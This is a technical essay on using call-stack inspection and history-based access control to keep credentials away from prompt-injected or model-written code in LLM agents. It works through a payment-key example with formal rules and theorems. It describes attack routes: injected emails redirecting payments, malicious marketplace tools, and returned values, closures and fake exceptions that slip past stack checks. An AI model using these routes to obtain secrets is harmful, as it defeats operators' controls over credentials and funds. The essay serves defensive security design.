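# Can checking the call stack keep secrets from injected or model-written code in LLM agents?

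## How agents hold secrets, and what a caller check would do

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying an invoice, and ordinary software to carry them out. Many of these actions need a credential. A payment service, for example, accepts instructions only from a program that presents the right API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. So an agent needs access to secrets, and it has that access while it reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote and, in many designs, while it runs code that the model has just written.

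One proposed safeguard is a caller check, meaning any run-time test that allows or refuses an operation depending on which code requests it. For example, the payment tool can get the payment key, but a script the model has just written gets an error if it requests the same key. Java and Microsoft's .NET both had earlier versions of this check, so that components from more and less trusted origins could run inside one program. Whether it helps an agent depends largely on how the agent is built, especially where the secret is held and where the model's code runs.

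### The agent runtime

The agent runtime is the program that calls the language model, runs the tools the model selects and holds their credentials. The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description of the arguments it takes. The model replies with either prose or a structured tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The runtime extracts the arguments, runs the tool and sends the output back to the model in the next request. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The model sees each tool's description and results but not its code.

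Tool code runs in the middle of that cycle. The operator (whoever sets up the agent) wrote or installed this code, and the model can call it through the runtime. To make a payment, the model calls `pay_invoice` with a payee and an amount, the tool code fetches the key and contacts the payment service, and the model receives a line confirming the transfer. The key need not appear in anything the model reads.

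This arrangement separates roles that older software usually combines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different entities. The paper calls several of these principals, meaning people, organisations or agents whose permissions count in a decision. It argues that authorization should be decided when the tool is called, and that a valid credential is little help at that point because the remaining question is whether the right principal authorized this particular action.

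Outsiders can also influence the model's choice of action by planting instructions, called injected text, in material it reads. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment gives the example of a software project whose README file contains unusual instructions, which a coding agent might then incorporate into its actions. In such a case, the attacker needs no access to the operator's machine and runs no code on it.

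An agent's runtime usually has little to contain a fault. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents such as OpenClaw that people install on their own computers. It describes the runtime as a pipeline with a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a loader for add-ons, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. Every stage runs with the agent's full privileges, so a fault in any of them can reach the shell, the files and the stored credentials. The study collected 446 published advisories about such faults in OpenClaw's source code alone. A caller check would be one way to separate privileges within the runtime.

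### How model-written code comes to run there

Many agents use model-written code, meaning small programs that the model produces during a task and the runtime executes. If the model could only fill in arguments for fixed tools, there would be untrusted arguments but no untrusted code to check. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the company's smolagents library, argues for model-written code because a program can nest one action inside another, store a result such as an image in a variable, and define a function for reuse, all of which are awkward in a list of separate tool requests. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* adds that one program can make several dependent calls and return only the final answer, so the model doesn't have to read the intermediate data.

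The program may run in the same process as the agent runtime (a process is a running program with its own memory) or in a separate one. The smolagents tutorial says the library runs code in the same process by default, using a purpose-built interpreter that restricts which modules the code may import and limits the number of operations. The tutorial also says this interpreter is not completely secure. The library's reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, says the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and that untrusted code belongs in a remote executor, such as a Docker container or a hosted service. The local executor keeps its state between runs and lets the operator give the model's code ordinary tool functions to call. Trusted and untrusted code therefore call each other directly, the situation caller checks were invented for.

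Even with a separate process, developers must choose whether the runtime goes inside or outside the sandbox, an environment closed off from the host machine. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, documents both layouts. In the first, the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, so its API keys must be there too. In the second, the agent runs outside and uses the sandbox as a tool for executing code, so the keys stay outside. A caller check is most relevant in the first layout and in the same-process arrangement. In the second layout, a request from model-written code reaches the runtime as a message from another process, so there is no shared call stack to examine.

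### Where the secret sits

The simplest place for a key is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a process when it starts. Any code in the process can usually read it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that even if a key is loaded from a secrets manager, the agent's code can read it once it is in the environment.

Agents also commonly keep secrets in a configuration object that the runtime passes to tools, so a secret's exposure depends on how many tools receive the object. OpenAI's *Context Management* describes a design in which the developer puts state and dependencies into one object. The model does not see this object, but all tool calls in the run can read or modify it. Vercel's *Pass state to AI SDK tools and agents with context* describes a narrower scheme in which each tool declares the values it needs and receives only those, so a third-party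 tool does not get another tool's API key. This improves on the shared object, but it limits only what the library passes to tools. Code in the same process can still read a key that is also stored in an environment variable.

A closure is a function bundled with variables from the place where the programmer defined it. Other code can call the function without being given the variables. In an example from Cloudflare's documentation, the host program defines a request function that attaches an access token to each outgoing request. The model's code runs in an isolated environment and receives the function but not the token. Part of the protection comes from the isolation, because the variable stays on the host's side. How well a closure hides its variables from code in the same process depends on the programming language.

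The last option is to take the secret out of the agent's environment and give it to a broker, a separate program that adds the credential to approved requests on their way out. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends this pattern. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own employer, called a vault, in a small test of 16 probes. Code in the sandbox, which held no credential, prepared a GitHub API request with no authorization header and got back an authenticated reply. The researchers also point out that a vault doesn't limit what the key can do, so an agent that never sees a token with write access can still request a destructive action that uses it.

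Secrets also leak from all these places. When a user pastes a key into a prompt, copies turn up in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, according to Kenney and colleagues. Printed output is another route. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agent frameworks capture whatever a skill (a package that extends an agent) prints and pass it to the model. Information exposure accounts for 80.5% of the vulnerable skills in that study's sample. A caller check where the secret is handed out does not protect copies that already exist elsewhere.

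Such a check also needs a function that all code must call to get the secret. Real systems have functions roughly like this. In DataRobot's *Tool authentication (drtools)*, tool code calls `resolve_secret`, and a setting determines whether the value comes from the current request's headers or the server's configuration. A caller check would add a condition about the code making the call.

### The stack inspection rule

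To apply such a condition, a program needs a record of which code is calling. This is usually the call stack, the list of function calls in progress. When one function calls another, the language adds an entry, called a frame, to the top of the list, and removes it when the called function returns. If the runtime calls `pay_invoice` and `pay_invoice` calls a function that fetches the key, the stack holds a frame for each call during the fetch, with the newest on top.

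Frames become useful for security once each carries a label for code provenance, that is, where a piece of code came from: the operator, a third party or the model. A policy then turns provenance into permissions. (The provenance of data is a separate subject. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, use "execution provenance" for a record of a whole agent run, including the documents, tool outputs and memory items that fed into it. A call stack holds nothing so broad.)

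Java and .NET popularized a caller check called stack inspection. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) describes the basic rule, in which trusted code checks that every direct and indirect caller on the stack has the required permission before it accesses a protected resource. The permissions in force are the intersection of all the frames' permissions, so access is refused if even one frame lacks the required permission.

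The reason for going through the whole stack is the confused deputy, a program with authority that someone without it leads into misusing it. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told the story behind the name in 1988. A timesharing company had given its compiler the right to write files in the compiler's own directory, so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them supplied the name of the billing file. The compiler asked to open it, the operating system found that the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which of them it meant to use for a given file. (Hardy drew a different lesson from this than the designers of stack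 inspection did. He wanted capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and give the right to use it, so that the user would have to hand over the right to a file along with its name.)

Applied strictly, the rule would block a lot of harmless work. Fournet and Gordon give the example of a trusted routine that draws on the screen and also writes to a log file. A web applet may draw on the screen but may not write files, so the routine would fail whenever an applet called it. Trusted code can therefore use a grant, an override that makes it responsible for its callers. Java calls this `doPrivileged` and .NET calls it `Assert`. *Generating Stack-based Access Control Policies* (2013) says that Java searches from the newest frame towards the oldest and stops successfully at a frame that has made a grant, provided every frame searched before it had the permission. Code cannot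 grant a permission it does not hold. The handbook *Securing Java* explains an early form of the mechanism, in which a grant was a flag on the frame. Untrusted code could not set the flag, which disappeared when the frame finished its work.

Modern agent runtimes do much of their work asynchronously, starting a network request and resuming when the response arrives. By then, the original callers may no longer be on the stack. A context variable can keep a record of the caller, because the runtime carries its value along a chain of calls without passing it as an argument. Python provides `contextvars` for this, and Node.js provides `AsyncLocalStorage`. A runtime could set a context variable to "payment tool" before starting that tool, and the function guarding the key could read it later. The check would then depend on a value that some code set, rather than on the stack frames themselves.

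### A running example

Suppose the secret is a payment key, and that code can obtain it only by calling `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")`, a function belonging to the runtime. The call succeeds only if every frame on the stack holds the permission "pay", subject to grants. The policy is as follows:

| Code | Permissions |
| --- | --- |
| Agent runtime | pay, mail, net |
| Payment tool | pay, net |
| Model-written code | net |

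"Mail" covers the key for the email account, and "net" covers network access. In an ordinary payment, the runtime calls the payment tool, which calls `get_secret`. The permissions common to all the frames are "pay" and "net", so `get_secret` releases the payment key. If the payment tool asked for the email key, `get_secret` would refuse because the tool lacks "mail".

Now suppose the agent writes its actions as code, and the model writes a legitimate three-line program that looks up an invoice and calls the payment tool. The stack now includes a frame for model-written code, so the only permission common to all the frames is "net", and the payment fails. To make the agent usable, the author of the payment tool has to add a grant for "pay". The search then stops at the tool's frame and the payment goes through, but the tool is now responsible for whatever payee and amount the model's program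 passed to it. Any code-writing agent that is supposed to make payments through the tool will need this grant.

Four cases put the arrangement under strain.

In case 1, injected text leads the model to call the trusted payment tool with an attacker's arguments. For example, an email says that a supplier has changed banks, and the model requests a payment to the new account. Only the operator's code runs. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content directs actions taken with the human user's authority.

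In case 2, model-written code calls `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")` itself. The model may have written the call because of injected text or by mistake.

In case 3, trusted code uses a value or a callback that model-written code produced. The model's program might compute an account number and return it, and after the program finishes, the runtime passes the number to the payment tool. Or the program might supply a callback (a function for other code to call later) that formats the receipt, and the payment tool might call it while the tool is still running.

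In case 4, hostile code sits inside a tool labelled trusted. The operator installs a payment tool from a marketplace and gives it "pay" and "net", not knowing that its author added a few lines that copy the key. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of over 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub, so operators face this risk in practice.

Proofs about stack inspection, reported bypasses, the history of deployed systems and experiments on agents are relevant to different parts of these cases. It helps to ask three questions about each piece of evidence.

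Is the label on the code right? The rule takes the permissions in the table as given, and somebody had to assign them.

A caller check may not cover everything that influenced a request. A payment request, for example, also has a payee and an amount, which may come from sources the check doesn't examine.

A caller check works only if the code asking for the secret can't tamper with the check or read the secret another way. In the example, we assume that `get_secret` is the only route to the key. In a real process, the operator has to establish this.

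## What stack inspection has been proved to guarantee

In Case 2 of the running example, model-written code calls `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")` itself, which is close to the problem that stack inspection was built to solve. Researchers have proved several theorems about stack inspection that cover Case 2 under certain conditions. One condition rules out the grant that the payment tool needs, so the theorems fit best with an agent whose model-written code can't pay anyone.

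### The rules

Fournet and Gordon work in a lambda-calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs consist of functions and calls to functions. Pottier, Skalka and Smith had already extended it with permissions. At each moment, two sets of permissions apply to the running code. The static set S holds the permissions on that code's own label. The dynamic set D holds the permissions actually in force once the callers count too, and it is never larger than S. A program starts with every permission in both sets. After that, three constructs matter:

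- A frame, written R[e], marks the expression e as code whose label carries the permissions R. On entry, S becomes R and D becomes D ∩ R, so D keeps only what the callers and the new code have in common.
- A grant, written `grant R in e`, changes D to D ∪ (R ∩ S) while e runs.
- A test, written `test R then e else f`, runs e if R ⊆ D and runs f otherwise.

The R ∩ S in the grant rule stops code from granting a permission that its own label lacks. When the expression inside a frame or grant produces its value, the frame or grant goes away and the earlier S and D apply again. `fail` stops the program with a security error. Most checks test whether one permission is in D, then continue if it is and fail if it isn't.

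A trusted loader, not the programmer, puts a frame around the body of every function, according to where the code came from. If untrusted code could write its own frames, it could give itself any right.

The paper's examples use two permissions, screenIO and fileIO. Code labelled Applet has only screenIO, and code labelled System has both. `readFile` is a System function that tests for fileIO and then reads the named file. When an applet calls `readFile "secrets"`, entering the applet's code has already reduced S and D to {screenIO}. Entering `readFile` raises S to {screenIO, fileIO}, but D becomes {screenIO} ∩ {screenIO, fileIO} = {screenIO}, so the test for fileIO fails. When System code calls `readFile "version"`, D contains fileIO throughout, so the test succeeds and the call returns "Build 2601".

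A check on the immediate caller alone would give the same two answers. But it would fail for `displayFile`, a System function that calls `readFile` and puts the result on the screen, because the immediate caller of `readFile` is then always trusted. Under the full rule, an applet's call to `displayFile "secrets"` fails, because the applet's frame reduces D to {screenIO} and the later System frames can't add anything back.

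`readVersion` is a deliberate exception. It is a System function that grants fileIO and then calls `readFile "version"`. An applet's call arrives with D = {screenIO}. The grant turns this into {screenIO} ∪ ({fileIO} ∩ {screenIO, fileIO}), which is both permissions, so the applet gets its version string. If the applet tried the same grant in its own code, it would add {fileIO} ∩ {screenIO}, the empty set. `readVersion` hard-codes the file name instead of taking one from its caller, so the grant exposes no other file.

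The frame rule also applies when trusted code calls untrusted code, for instance when a library calls the `ToString` method of an object that an applet supplied. D shrinks on entry to the method, so the method can't use the library's permissions while it runs.

### Case 2, frame by frame

The same rules apply to the running example's policy. Column S in the table below lists its permissions, and `get_secret` has the same permissions as the runtime. The table shows D along three routes from a model-written program to the key: a direct call, a call through the payment tool, and a call through the payment tool after the tool's author has added a grant of "pay".

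| Step | S | D, direct call | D, through the tool | D, through the tool with a grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent runtime | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net |
| Model-written code | net | net | net | net |
| Payment tool | pay, net | (not called) | net | net |
| Grant of "pay" | pay, net | (none) | (none) | pay, net |
| `get_secret` | pay, mail, net | net | net | pay, net |
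| Test for "pay" | | fails | fails | passes |

The direct call is Case 2, and it fails. The model's program can't change this by making its own grant, because {pay} ∩ {net} is empty. The tool's grant doesn't help either, because the tool isn't running during a direct call. Once a model-written frame has reduced D to "net", only a later grant by code that holds "pay" can restore "pay". An operator who wants to know how model-written code could cause a release of the key therefore needs to look only at the grants of "pay".

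Reading those grants may not be enough to guarantee security. Fournet and Gordon warn that carefully analysing code that manipulates permissions can reveal problems without giving any strong guarantee, because the check depends only on the calls in progress and ignores shared state, concurrency and returned values. The payment tool is a harder case than `readVersion` because its author can't fix the payee in advance. Once the tool has the key, no rule in the calculus stops it from returning the key to the model's program, the way `readVersion` returns the file's text to the applet.

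The tool's author can at least limit which code reaches the grant. Banerjee and Naumann (2013) show how in *A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Stack Inspection*, using a password file as an example. Ordinary users hold a permission p to change passwords, and the root account holds both p and w, the permission to write the file. A root-owned function, `passwd`, tests for p, and only then grants w and writes the new password. A user's program fails if it calls the writing function directly or tries to grant itself w, but a call to `passwd` succeeds. A payment tool could follow the same pattern with an extra permission, say "request payment", which the operator gives to only some model-written programs. That would determine which code may start a payment, but not who receives the money.

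### Walking the stack or carrying the set

In these rules the computation carries D along with it, but in Java it doesn't. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes two ways to implement the check. With eager evaluation, the system updates the permissions in force whenever a thread moves between code with different labels. With lazy evaluation, which Java uses, the system works out the permissions only when a check occurs, by walking the stack. Programs cross between labels much more often than they check permissions, so most eager updates would be unnecessary.

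The two methods give the same answers. Fournet and Gordon prove this by defining the stack walk separately and letting it allow access if it reaches the end of the stack without a refusal. They show that the walk allows exactly the permissions in D, so a program takes the same next step under either definition.

Banerjee and Naumann proved the equivalence independently, in a 2001 technical report that became their 2013 paper. They give each program two mathematical meanings, one that depends on a whole stack of frames and one that depends only on the current label and a set of permissions, and show that the results agree. The central step is to show that when a frame is added to the stack, the walk allows the permissions it allowed before, intersected with the new frame's permissions. Their language is typed and has built-in recursion, while Fournet and Gordon's is untyped, so the result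 doesn't depend on one choice of formalism.

The papers differ on what happens when the walk reaches the end of the stack without finding a grant. In Banerjee and Naumann's version, it refuses. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, report that Netscape's system also refused, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed access. The equivalence holds either way, as long as the carried set starts empty for refusal or full for access. For an agent, the choice matters when part of the call history is missing, as it may be after an asynchronous wait, because a walk that allows access by default treats the missing callers as trusted.

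Wallach and Felten call the eager method security-passing style. Every procedure receives the current security state as a hidden argument and passes it on in each call. They proved that their decision procedure matches Java's algorithm, although they had to work from pseudocode because the algorithm had no formal definition. Wallach, Appel and Felten (2000), in *SAFKASI*, then built a prototype that adds the argument by rewriting Java programs before the system loads them, with no change to the Java virtual machine. The prototype ran at a reasonable speed, but slower than ordinary stack inspection.

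### A context variable as the hidden argument

A context variable passes along a chain of calls as this argument does. (Wallach and Felten made a similar comparison in 1998 with early Lisp's dynamic variables, which take their values from the caller's environment.) An agent runtime could therefore implement security-passing style by keeping D in a context variable. Before running a function whose label is R, it would replace D with D ∩ R, and it would restore the old value when the function returned or raised an exception. A grant would add permissions temporarily in the same way, and `get_secret` would check whether the variable contained "pay". If the runtime did this at every call, the check would give the same result as a stack walk.

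Banerjee and Naumann prove their equivalence only for what they call standard expressions, in which every function body has a label, so the runtime updates D at every call. Suppose the payment tool has granted "pay", so that D is {pay, net}, and then calls a function from the model's program to format the receipt. If the runtime doesn't update D on entry to that function, D is still {pay, net} inside it, and the model's function can fetch the payment key. If the function has a label, D drops to {net} on entry and the request for the key fails.

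Storing only the name of the current tool is simpler but gives a weaker check. When a model-written program calls the payment tool, the stored name changes from "model code" to "payment tool", and `get_secret` can no longer detect that the model's program made the call. This has the same effect as every tool granting all its permissions to every caller.

A new thread has a new stack, so a stack walk inside it would miss the code that started it. According to Oracle, Java handles this by copying the parent thread's security context when the parent creates the new thread, which may be some time before the new thread runs. Java also lets code take a snapshot of its context and send it to another thread with a request. An agent runtime that uses a context variable has to do the equivalent for each task and queue. If model-written code can start a task in which D is reset to its full initial value,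 the task can get the key.

Finally, restricted code must not be able to set the variable. The language implementation creates stack frames, and ordinary code cannot control their labels. But a context variable is an ordinary value, so code that can write to it can add "pay" to D, and this is hard to prevent in Python or JavaScript.

### What the security theorems cover

Two implementations can agree with each other without protecting anything. Fournet and Gordon therefore tried to state what stack inspection guarantees about untrusted code in general, which they found "surprisingly hard". (The full proofs are in Fournet and Gordon's technical report for Microsoft Research.)

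They needed a formal stand-in for harm, and they reused `fail` for it. In the examples above, `fail` was a refusal. In the theorems it marks the dangerous operation itself, such as the raw read of a file or the release of the payment key, and a program does something dangerous if it reaches `fail`. Now let U be the most that untrusted code may hold. For model-written code in the running example, U is {net}. The theorems place two requirements on the whole program, including its trusted parts:

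- Every dangerous operation sits behind a test that demands at least one permission outside U.
- No grant anywhere in the program names a permission outside U.

Theorem 5 covers untrusted code on its own. If a program meets both requirements and runs under the label U, it never does anything dangerous. This is because D starts out inside U, entering a frame can only shrink D, and the permitted grants can only add permissions that belong to U. D therefore never contains anything outside U, so every test in front of a dangerous operation fails.

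In Case 2, this result means that no program the model writes can make `get_secret` release the payment key, whichever trusted functions it calls and in whatever order. But Fournet and Gordon point out that a plain sandbox with the constant permission set U would enforce the same policy without inspecting the stack.

Theorem 6 covers untrusted code inside a larger trusted program, where stack inspection ought to be more useful than a sandbox. It applies to steps in which the program runs some code with the label U, discards the result and continues. If the program finishes, it would also finish with that untrusted code deleted, and with the corresponding outcome. So if the full program did something dangerous, the trusted code would have done it anyway.

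This guarantee is narrow. Theorem 6 doesn't apply once trusted code uses what model-written code returns, such as an invoice total or an account number, and using that result is usually the main reason to run the code. The calculus also leaves out shared variables, exception handling and concurrency, which give untrusted code other ways to influence trusted code. The rule on grants is strict enough to exclude even `readVersion`, which only lets applets' callers read one harmless file.

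It also excludes the payment tool, whose grant of "pay" is outside {net}, so neither theorem protects the payment key in an agent whose model-written code can make payments through the tool. Theorem 5 can still protect the email key if we set U to {pay, net} and count only the release of that key as dangerous. The tool's grant is then within U, and the theorem applies as long as no function the model's code can reach grants "mail". For the payment key, we have only the calculation in the table, which shows that a direct call fails but doesn't limit what the model's program can achieve through the tool. Fournet and Gordon prove broader theorems, but for modified rules that track more than the calls in progress.

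Banerjee and Naumann's "Safety" theorem is about a different problem, which is avoiding refusals while a program runs. Their method analyses the program beforehand to work out which permissions it needs, and a program that starts with at least those permissions will never be refused. This could be useful for model-written code, since a program that stops halfway with a security error may already have paid one of two invoices. It doesn't prevent a program from misusing the permissions it has.

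### When the compiler changes the stack

A stack walk depends on which frames are in memory, and compilers rearrange frames to save time and space. One common optimization is tail-call elimination. When a function's last action is to call another function, its own frame is no longer needed, so the compiler drops it and the called function returns directly to the earlier caller.

Suppose System code calls an applet whose last action is to call `displayFile "secrets"`. With ordinary calls, the applet's frame is still on the stack when the check runs, so the read fails. Tail-call elimination removes that frame before the check, so the stack walk finds only System frames and the file appears on the screen. A model-written program that ends with `return get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")` also ends in a tail call.

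Inlining causes similar trouble because the compiler copies a function's body into its caller, and the copied code then runs with the caller's label. Fournet and Gordon show that both optimizations are often harmless. For example, a compiler can safely eliminate a tail call if the caller's label has every permission that the called function's label has and the caller hasn't made a grant. Calls within one component usually meet this condition, but calls from model-written code to `get_secret` don't.

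Clements and Felleisen proved in *A Tail-Recursive Semantics for Stack Inspections* that a language can have both stack inspection and full tail-call elimination. Language designers had concluded that they had to choose between the two. According to Clements and Felleisen, this was part of the reason that Java's designers left tail-call elimination out, and .NET turned it off where code used security operations.

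They observed that, for any one permission, most frames don't affect the walk. The walk passes frames that hold the permission without granting it, and stops at the newest frame that either lacks the permission or grants it. A long run of frames therefore reduces to a small table that lists "no", "grant" or nothing for each permission. Their abstract machine attaches this table to the frame that survives a tail call, and updates the table instead of adding another frame.

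They illustrate the saving with a loop in which user code and system code keep calling each other, each time as the last step. A machine that keeps every frame eventually runs out of memory. Their machine needs only one table, which stops changing after the first round. They prove that the two machines produce the same results for every program, and that the new machine's memory use grows no faster than that of a machine with full tail-call elimination. Their version checks grants against labels before the program runs, whereas Fournet and Gordon's checks them during the run. They conjecture that a direct modification of Fournet and Gordon's rules would work equally well.

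In *thinking about proper implementation of tail calls*, a message to an OpenJDK mailing list, Rose (2013) quotes Arnold Schwaighofer's thesis on a prototype for Java's HotSpot virtual machine. The prototype compressed the stack lazily because updating a table would have slowed down every tail call between code with different permissions, even in programs that never came close to filling the stack.

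Security-passing style avoids the problem because the permissions are in an argument and don't depend on which frames survive. Wallach and Felten list compatibility with inlining and tail-call elimination among its benefits. But it requires rewriting every procedure in every system library to pass the argument along, as Clements and Felleisen note. In their own scheme, code without annotations has all permissions. System libraries can therefore run unchanged, but if the runtime fails to annotate a piece of model-written code, that code also gets all permissions.

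### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs are about small formal languages, and they apply to a real system only if it shares certain properties with those languages, including type safety. In a type-safe language, a program can't treat an integer as a memory address or read past the end of an array. Wallach and Felten describe type safety as the foundation of Java's security, because it lets a module keep a variable private and put a check at each of the few entry points that lead to it. If model-written code could read the process's memory directly, it could take the key without calling `get_secret`, whatever the values of S and D.

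The proofs also assume that the labels are right. The calculus takes a function's permissions as given, and a theorem about code with the label {pay, net} holds whether or not the code's author is honest. So in Case 4, where the operator has installed a malicious payment tool and trusted it with "pay", the tool can fetch the key without breaking any rules.

The remaining assumption is that code cannot bypass the check. In the file example, applet code can refer to `readFile` but not to the primitive operation that reads the file. Banerjee and Naumann likewise assume that a check guards each dangerous operation, and they leave other methods to confirm this. An agent runtime breaks this assumption if it guards the payment key with `get_secret` but also leaves a copy in an environment variable that model-written code can read.

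## What the call stack forgets: returned values, callbacks and exceptions

When untrusted code returns, its frame leaves the stack and D, the set of permissions in force, goes back to its earlier value. The code's result has no label of its own. In Case 3, a model-written program computes an account number and returns it, and the runtime passes the number to the payment tool. By the time the tool requests the key, nothing on the stack shows that the model's program ran. Bartoletti, Degano and Ferrari (2005), in *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies*, attribute the main weaknesses of stack inspection to the fact that the stack holds only a fragment of the whole execution.

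### Acting after the frame has gone

Fournet and Gordon give the example of a System function called `foolishDisplayFile`, which runs a function supplied by its caller to get a file name, then passes the name to `displayFile`. Suppose an applet supplies a function that returns "secrets". While that function runs, D is {screenIO}, so the function couldn't read the file itself. When it returns, D goes back to {screenIO, fileIO}, the test for fileIO succeeds, and the file's contents appear on the screen. If the applet calls `displayFile "secrets"` directly, the same test fails. The applet chooses the file in both programs, but its frame is still on the stack during the test only when it calls `displayFile` directly.

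Their `fileHandler` example uses a closure. `fileHandler` is a System function that takes a file name and another function, and returns a closure that will read the file and hand over its contents when somebody calls it. The attack goes as follows:

1. A trusted program, `main`, calls an applet.
2. The applet calls `fileHandler` with the name "secrets" and an applet function, `leak`, that displays whatever it receives.
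3. `fileHandler` builds the closure without reading the file, so no test runs yet. The closure's code comes from `fileHandler` and therefore has the label System.
4. The applet returns the closure to `main`, and the applet's frame disappears.
5. `main` calls the closure. There are only System frames on the stack, so the file read succeeds and `leak` receives the contents.

This time the applet's code gets the contents of the file, whereas in `foolishDisplayFile` it only chose what the user would see. Fournet and Gordon say the pattern is very common in object-oriented programs. Trusted code often calls methods on an object that untrusted code returned, and has no simple way to find out what the object contains.

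`fileHandler` could test for fileIO before building the closure, but only if the programmer knew in advance which permissions the closure would need. A more general defence is to save D when a program creates the closure and restore it when the closure runs, as Java did for new threads. For other callbacks, Oracle's *Secure Coding Guidelines for Java SE* told programmers to do this by hand in the Java versions that still had stack inspection. A library that accepts event handlers should save the current security context when a program registers a handler, and later run the handler in that context. The guidelines warn that malicious code can do harm without being on the stack, for instance by sending events to a file-chooser window that can change files. They also tell programmers to check that the saved context exists, because Java treats a missing one as adding no restrictions.

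Exceptions can have the same effect as returned values. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a trusted class that keeps the name of a temporary file in a variable and calls a method named `proceed` to do its work. If `proceed` throws a system exception, the class's exception handler deletes the temporary file. An untrusted plug-in replaces `proceed` with its own version, which changes the variable to the name of a password file and tries to delete that file. The attempt fails because the plug-in's frame is on the stack. The plug-in then catches the security error and throws a fake "Out of memory" exception, which removes its frame from the stack and starts the trusted handler. The handler deletes the password file.

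### Case 3 under stack inspection

Case 3 has the same structure as `foolishDisplayFile`. D is {net} while the model's program computes the account number. When the program returns, D goes back to all three permissions. The runtime then calls the payment tool, D becomes {pay, net}, and `get_secret` releases the key.

When the model's program called the payment tool itself, the payment failed until the tool's author added a grant of "pay". If the program instead returns the account number and the runtime calls the tool, the payment succeeds under the original policy, without that grant. A developer trying to get rid of a security error could easily make this change without noticing that the model's code still chooses who gets the money.

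A payment tool could also reproduce the `fileHandler` problem. Suppose it has a function that takes a payee and an amount and returns a closure for making the payment later. The model's program can call this function and return the closure to the runtime. When the runtime calls the closure, the stack contains only the runtime and the tool.

If the receipt callback in Case 3 has its own label, it can't fetch the key while it runs. But the tool regains "pay" as soon as the callback returns, and it may use the returned text in its next privileged operation.

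### Keeping a record of what has run

Abadi and Fournet describe the general problem with three pieces of code. A calls B, B returns, and then A calls C. C's behavior may depend on what B returned or changed, but B's frame is no longer on the stack. They argue that A can't be relied on to check B's work, because A may be a library function whose author never considered security, and stack inspection was appealing partly because nobody had to rewrite such functions. In an object-oriented program, it may also be impossible to know before run time which code will act as B.

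They proposed history-based access control, in which the current rights depend on all the code that has run, including code that has returned. The runtime keeps these rights in a variable H. Whenever code with static rights S runs, H becomes H ∩ S, and it stays reduced after the code returns. Security tests use H instead of the stack.

This rule stops all three attacks. In `foolishDisplayFile`, running the applet's function removes fileIO from H, so the later test fails. The closure from `fileHandler` fails for the same reason, as does the exception handler, which starts with the reduced rights the plug-in left behind. H records nothing about data, so it doesn't matter whether the untrusted code passed on a value, changed a shared variable or threw an exception. Abadi and Fournet describe their method as a pragmatic approximation to information-flow control, which tracks how data moves through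 a program.

Keeping the rights in an ordinary variable, H, also avoids problems with compiler optimizations. Tail-call elimination changes the stack but not H, and a compiler can inline a function if it also copies the instruction that updates H. Many updates are unnecessary because H is often already within the static rights of the code about to run. Abadi and Fournet had not built the method into .NET and gave no performance measurements.

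History-based control never grants more rights than stack inspection. The history-based rights H and the stack-inspection rights D start out equal, and a call intersects both with the same static rights. When the call returns, D goes back to its value before the call, while H can be at most its own value before the call, so H stays within D. A program moved from stack inspection to history-based control may therefore run into additional security errors.

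### Restoring rights with Grant and Accept

If H could only shrink, most programs would soon be unable to do anything, so Abadi and Fournet give trusted code two ways to regain rights. In the formulas below, R is the value of H before a block of code runs, Q is the value of H at the end of the block, S is the static rights of the code containing the block, and P is the set of rights the programmer names.

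- **Grant** is for trusted code that runs after, or on behalf of, less trusted code. The block starts with R ∪ (P ∩ S). After the block, H becomes R ∩ Q, so the extra rights disappear and any rights lost inside the block stay lost.
- **Accept** is for trusted code that calls less trusted code and wants to carry on afterwards. The block starts with R. If it finishes normally, H becomes Q ∪ (P ∩ R ∩ S), which restores the named rights if the code had them before. If the block ends in an uncaught exception, nothing comes back.

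These formulas come from Banerjee and Naumann's 2005 paper *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*, which gives Abadi and Fournet's informal design a precise semantics. Banerjee and Naumann prove that no command in their language, including Grant and Accept, ends with more rights than it started with.

The programmer who writes an Accept takes responsibility for the effects of the untrusted code, and should check them before the block ends. In Case 3, the runtime's developer could put the model's program inside an Accept for "pay" and check the account number against a list of known suppliers. The table traces the rights in force for the returned account number. The last two columns add either this Accept or a Grant of "pay" in the payment tool.

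| Step | Stack inspection | History | History, Accept in runtime | History, Grant in tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime starts | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net |
| Model's program runs | net | net | net | net |
| Runtime continues | pay, mail, net | net | pay, net | net |
| Payment tool starts | pay, net | net | pay, net | net |
| Tool calls `get_secret` | pay, net | net | pay, net | pay, net |
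| Test for "pay" | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The last column is a problem for code-writing agents. The payment tool already needs a grant before model-written programs can call it directly, and that grant also lets Case 3 through under history-based control. The grant restores "pay" regardless of the account number or where it came from. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove the grant, route every payment through the runtime, and rely on the check inside the Accept.

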